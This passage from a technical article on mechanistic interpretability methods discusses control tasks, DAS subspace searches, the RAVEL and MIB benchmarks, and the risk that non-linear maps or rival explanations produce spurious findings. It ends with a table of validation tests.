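John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks for probes in 2019. A control task gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. If the probe predicts these labels nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real labels is only weak evidence of how the network organises them.

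CausalGym's control tasks apply the same idea to patching. In Pythia-1b, DAS's score and selectivity imply a control score of 7.40, so DAS could produce more than two thirds of its effect for answers unrelated to the grammar. When the search can get most of an effect for any answer, a large effect is weak evidence that the subspace carries the grammatical variable, though it may still do so.

To test whether the structure comes from training, the researcher repeats the whole search, with the same rank and number of pairs, in a copy of the network with random weights. A good score there means that the apparent structure came from the search or the inputs. Probes are especially likely to fail this test, because a random network can preserve most of the information in its input. For example, the day of the year was almost fully decodable from an untrained Pythia-1.4B.

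An untrained network that answers at chance is a weak control if it has no path from the site to the answer. Randomising only one component, as Makelov and colleagues did with the MLP in GPT-2 small, keeps the rest of the network trained and can be a more informative test.

### New words and new contexts

A subspace that passes tests on new words and sentence templates may still carry a different variable, if that variable changes in the same way as the named one in the new sentences. For example, if every singular noun in the training and test sets refers to a person and every plural noun to a group, testing on new nouns can't show whether the subspace carries grammatical number or the idea of a group.

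Failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because the model may still carry the variable in different directions. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) studied three-digit addition in the later layers, where attention no longer affects the answer. The directions for a digit depended on its context, the next-higher digit. Edits failed when they used directions from a different context. Rotating the directions with a map learned between the two contexts made the edits work, so the original edits failed because the model stores the digit differently in each context.

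A learned rotation also gives the researcher more freedom to make an edit succeed, so the study included negative controls, which did not restore the edits. Without these controls, we couldn't tell a real correspondence between contexts from a map flexible enough to connect anything.

### Comparing repeated runs

The principal angles between subspaces from repeated runs can show which dimensions are arbitrary. Suppose one run finds the subspace spanned by the first and second axes, and another finds the subspace spanned by the first and third. The principal angles are 0° and 90°. Both runs found the first axis, but their other dimensions are orthogonal, so the second dimension may be irrelevant. Patching the first axis alone would show whether one dimension is enough.

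The average principal angle doesn't show whether two planes share a direction. It is 45° when they share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular (angles of 0° and 90°), but also when both angles are 45° and they share none. Researchers should therefore report every angle. Two random planes in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so even 60° is far closer than chance.

If separate runs find the same subspace, the result is not a fluke of one search, but the subspace may still carry a different variable from the one it is named after. For example, if truth and the model's answer always match in the training pairs, every run can find the subspace that carries the answer. The runs should therefore also use different training pairs, preferably including some in which the candidate variables have different values.

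### Side effects

Patching a subspace named after one variable should not change other variables. If patching the subspace for a city's country also changes the language the model associates with the city, the subspace may carry the city's identity instead of its country. Testing only the country would miss this, because a patch that replaces the city's whole identity also gives the right country.

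Changing a model's activations along one variable's direction can also affect another variable, even when the two directions are perpendicular. Suppose sentiment lies along (1, 0) and tense along (0, 1), but the later layer that uses tense responds to 0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second. Moving the state by 1 along the sentiment direction then changes this layer's value for tense by 0.6. Probes could find the two variables along perpendicular directions without revealing this effect.

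*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) found this kind of side effect in an experiment with several known concepts. Most of the features responded to only one concept, yet steering a feature often affected many concepts, even under idealised conditions. The features hardly interacted with one another, so the side effects didn't depend on steering several at once. A researcher therefore has to measure how an intervention affects each of the other concepts.

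When two variables are under study, a double dissociation is a useful result. Patching one subspace changes the behaviour that depends on the first variable but not the behaviour that depends on the second, and patching the other subspace does the reverse. This rules out general damage, which would affect both behaviours. The noun and verb subspaces in BERT showed this pattern. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* also tests for it, with separate subspaces for what a model reports and what it reasons with.

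### RAVEL

RAVEL is a benchmark that includes the test for side effects. Its inputs ask about attributes of an entity, such as the country, continent and language of a city. Suppose the base city is Paris, the source city is Tokyo, and the researcher patches a subspace that should carry the country. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still answer "Europe" for the continent and "French" for the language.

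In the version that *MIB* uses, half of the base prompts ask about the patched attribute and half ask about another one. A patch that does nothing is right on the second half, so it scores about 50%. A patch that replaces the whole city also scores about 50%, because it is right only on the first half. The baseline can be higher when the cities often share an attribute. For example, two random cities are more likely to share a continent than a country, so doing nothing is more often correct for the continent.

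RAVEL's causal model treats the attributes as separate variables. If a language model computes the continent from the country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia. A patch that isolated the country perfectly would then lose points for changing the continent. A low score can therefore mean either that the method failed to separate the attributes or that they depend on each other inside the language model.

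### Scores on MIB

*MIB* uses RAVEL, multiple-choice questions, two-digit addition and the task with the names Mary and John to compare methods for finding a variable. DAS learns its own directions. Other methods start from fixed axes, such as neurons, principal components or sparse autoencoder features, and learn a mask that selects which ones to patch. Both the directions and the masks are trained on the causal model's answers, so even the results for principal components involve supervision.

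The table shows the percentage accuracy of interchange interventions in Llama-3.1-8B. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is the accuracy at the best layer.

| Method | City's country | City's continent | Position of the answer (MCQA) | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 58 (64) | 75 (83) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over neurons | 53 (59) | 68 (80) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) |
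| Mask over principal components | 48 (54) | 62 (74) | 53 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Mask over sparse-autoencoder features | 50 (57) | 64 (72) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Whole state | 47 (53) | 53 (62) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest scores in every column. As *MIB* notes, this is unsurprising because DAS is the only method that uses the causal model to build its directions. When the variable is the city's country, though, its average is only 8 points above that of a patch that does nothing. Neurons do better than principal components or sparse-autoencoder features in most of these comparisons, and *MIB* concludes that neither generally improves on neurons. It suggests that principal components may have done badly on the multiple-choice task because there were only about 100 examples to compute them from.

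DAS's lead is less consistent at the best layer. For the position of the answer in grade-school science questions, DAS scored 84% at its best layer in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 82% for the mask over neurons and 83% for the mask over principal components. For the carry in Gemma-2-2B, DAS reached 35% and the three masks reached 43 to 44%, although *MIB* regards all of that model's carry results as chance. Ranking methods by their average over layers partly rewards them for working at many sites, but a search for one good subspace needs only the best site.

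*MIB* leaves out every example on which the model gets the base or the source wrong. This makes the causal model's predictions easier to interpret, but it also makes the true answer and the model's answer identical on all the unpatched inputs, so the benchmark couldn't have exposed the mistake in the arithmetic study. High accuracy on *MIB* is evidence that a subspace carries the variable it is named after, rather than some other variable, only if the two variables predict different outputs on the benchmark's pairs.

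The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task opened the benchmark to outside teams. Participants uploaded their map and its location, and the organisers scored the submissions on private test data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports significant gains in finding causal variables, but these came from a single team, whose two methods used low-dimensional and non-linear projections.

A later method describes activations using local regions, each with its own directions, instead of one set of axes for the whole space. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports that it consistently beat the unsupervised methods on RAVEL and the multiple-choice task and was often competitive with the supervised ones. The comparison uses the new method's scores on validation data and the other methods' published scores, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

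### If the map may be any function

Non-linear projections may find variables that a linear subspace misses, but they can also succeed regardless of how the network solves the task. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if any reversible function can map activations to variables, practically any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task.

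The proof assumes that different inputs produce different states and that, for each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it. It also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

The carry example shows why such a map can succeed. Since every input has its own state, a flexible enough function can recover the full sum 1234 + 4321 from the state, calculate the carry, and put the result in one coordinate. After the researcher changes that coordinate from 0 to 1, the reverse function can return any state that makes the network answer 5565. The patch therefore succeeds on every pair, even if the network never computes a carry.

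Sutter and colleagues showed that gradient descent can find such maps in practice. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network and repeated the equality experiment of Geiger and colleagues. Accuracy fell sharply in the third layer with a rotation but was nearly perfect in every layer with the non-linear map. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy in untrained networks.

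The results on language models were more extreme. The task used sentences like those about Mary and John, and the variable was the order of the names. Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learn this task, but the non-linear maps still aligned them with the algorithm. The alignment was perfect in untrained models of every size tested, up to 410 million parameters. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map aligned it nearly perfectly at every step, including before training.

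However, the maps failed when the training and test sentences used different names. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting. Testing on new inputs is not a complete safeguard, since their maps did work on unseen sentences with familiar names. The new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in whatever the map could have memorised.

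### What this means for small linear subspaces

The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps. A rotation can't assign a convenient state to each input separately, because it applies the same few directions to every pair. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model learned the task, and approached perfect accuracy only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the variable is stored linearly, but that they can't justify the inference formally.

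A sufficiently flexible map will always succeed, so success with a linear map is stronger evidence than success with an unrestricted one. But that evidence still depends on the linear representation hypothesis, and we can't remove the dependence by trying more flexible maps until one works.

Linear maps can also be too flexible, so having few dimensions doesn't by itself make a subspace trustworthy. Even one direction in a 4,096-dimensional state has 4,095 adjustable numbers. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, and they suggest that in those cases the map may have learned part of the task. Where whole-state patching provides a reference, another possible explanation is that the training loss selected a direction with an inflated effect.

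*One mechanism for many mental spaces* responds to the theorem by restricting its map to be linear, comparing the results with random subspaces and the leakage baseline, and testing transfer between different kinds of context. This is a good answer to the objection that the map alone produces the results, but another linear subspace or causal model might still pass the same tests.

### Several explanations can fit

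Even a network with a handful of neurons can support many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute it from simpler steps, such as

$$(a \lor b) \land \lnot(a \land b) \qquad \text{or} \qquad (a \land \lnot b) \lor (b \land \lnot a).$$

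The first formula has a variable for "at least one input is true", and the second has one for "only *a* is true". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas up to the depth the network allows. They chose two and tried every group of neurons that could hold the intermediate variables. Both formulas matched the network perfectly under interventions, in 159 ways in total. More than one algorithm therefore fitted the network's behaviour, and the same algorithm could be assigned to different groups of neurons.

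The median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite order, first finding parts of the network that compute XOR alone and then interpreting them. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

The experiments used tiny networks, and the mappings assigned values to groups of neurons, not to rotated subspaces. Searching over rotated directions as well would add candidate mappings. Large language models might allow fewer rival explanations because they have to perform many tasks with the same neurons. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, which is some evidence for this. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

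Some alternatives matter more than others. In the AND network with the 20-degree rotation, every angle between about 14° and 23° gave perfect accuracy, but all these directions support much the same description. In the entailment experiment, the subspace could carry either one relation or the identities of two words. These are different accounts of what the network has computed by that layer, and repeating the same test more precisely can't distinguish between them.

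### Does an explanation need to be unique?

One answer is that an explanation needs only to be useful. Méloux and colleagues set out this position and trace it to the debate over dormant pathways, where Wu, Geiger and colleagues defended DAS partly by arguing that its subspaces predict and control behaviour. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

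Whether either name will do depends on how the subspace will be used. Someone who only wants to change a model's verdict on a calculation can use the subspace from the arithmetic study under either name. Someone who wants to detect false verdicts can't use it, because it only reproduces the model's verdict. Two explanations that agree on every tested input may also disagree in a new situation, in which case at most one remains useful.

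Preferring the simplest explanation helps only a little. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why an account should lose merely because it involves one more neuron. They suggest stricter criteria that account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out, or the use of several independent kinds of evidence. For a subspace, this means choosing tests according to the ways in which the result could be wrong:

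| Possible artefact | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The variable is decodable, but the model doesn't use the subspace | Ablate or patch the subspace and measure the output |
| Any change of this size would have the same effect | Patch random subspaces of equal rank, and add noise of equal length inside and outside the subspace |
| The search can produce any answer it is trained for | Repeat the search with arbitrary labels |
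| The search or the inputs supply the structure | Repeat the search in an untrained network, or randomise one component |
| The subspace depends on particular words or sentences | Test on new words and templates |
| Some dimensions are arbitrary | Compare subspaces from several seeds and training samples by every principal angle |
| The patch uses a dormant pathway | Patch the readable part alone, and patch the whole component |
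| The training loss inflates the effect | Compare with whole-state patching at the same site |
| The patch creates states that never occur naturally | Measure the distance to natural states, and repeat the patch in varied contexts |
| The subspace carries the model's answer, not the truth | Use inputs on which the model is wrong |
| The subspace carries the ingredients of the variable | Search inside it for each ingredient |
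| The subspace carries other attributes too | Ask about those attributes after the patch, as RAVEL does |
| A non-linear map computes the variable itself | Compare with a linear map, and test the map in an untrained network and on new names |
| Another causal model fits equally well | Use pairs for which the two causal models predict different answers |
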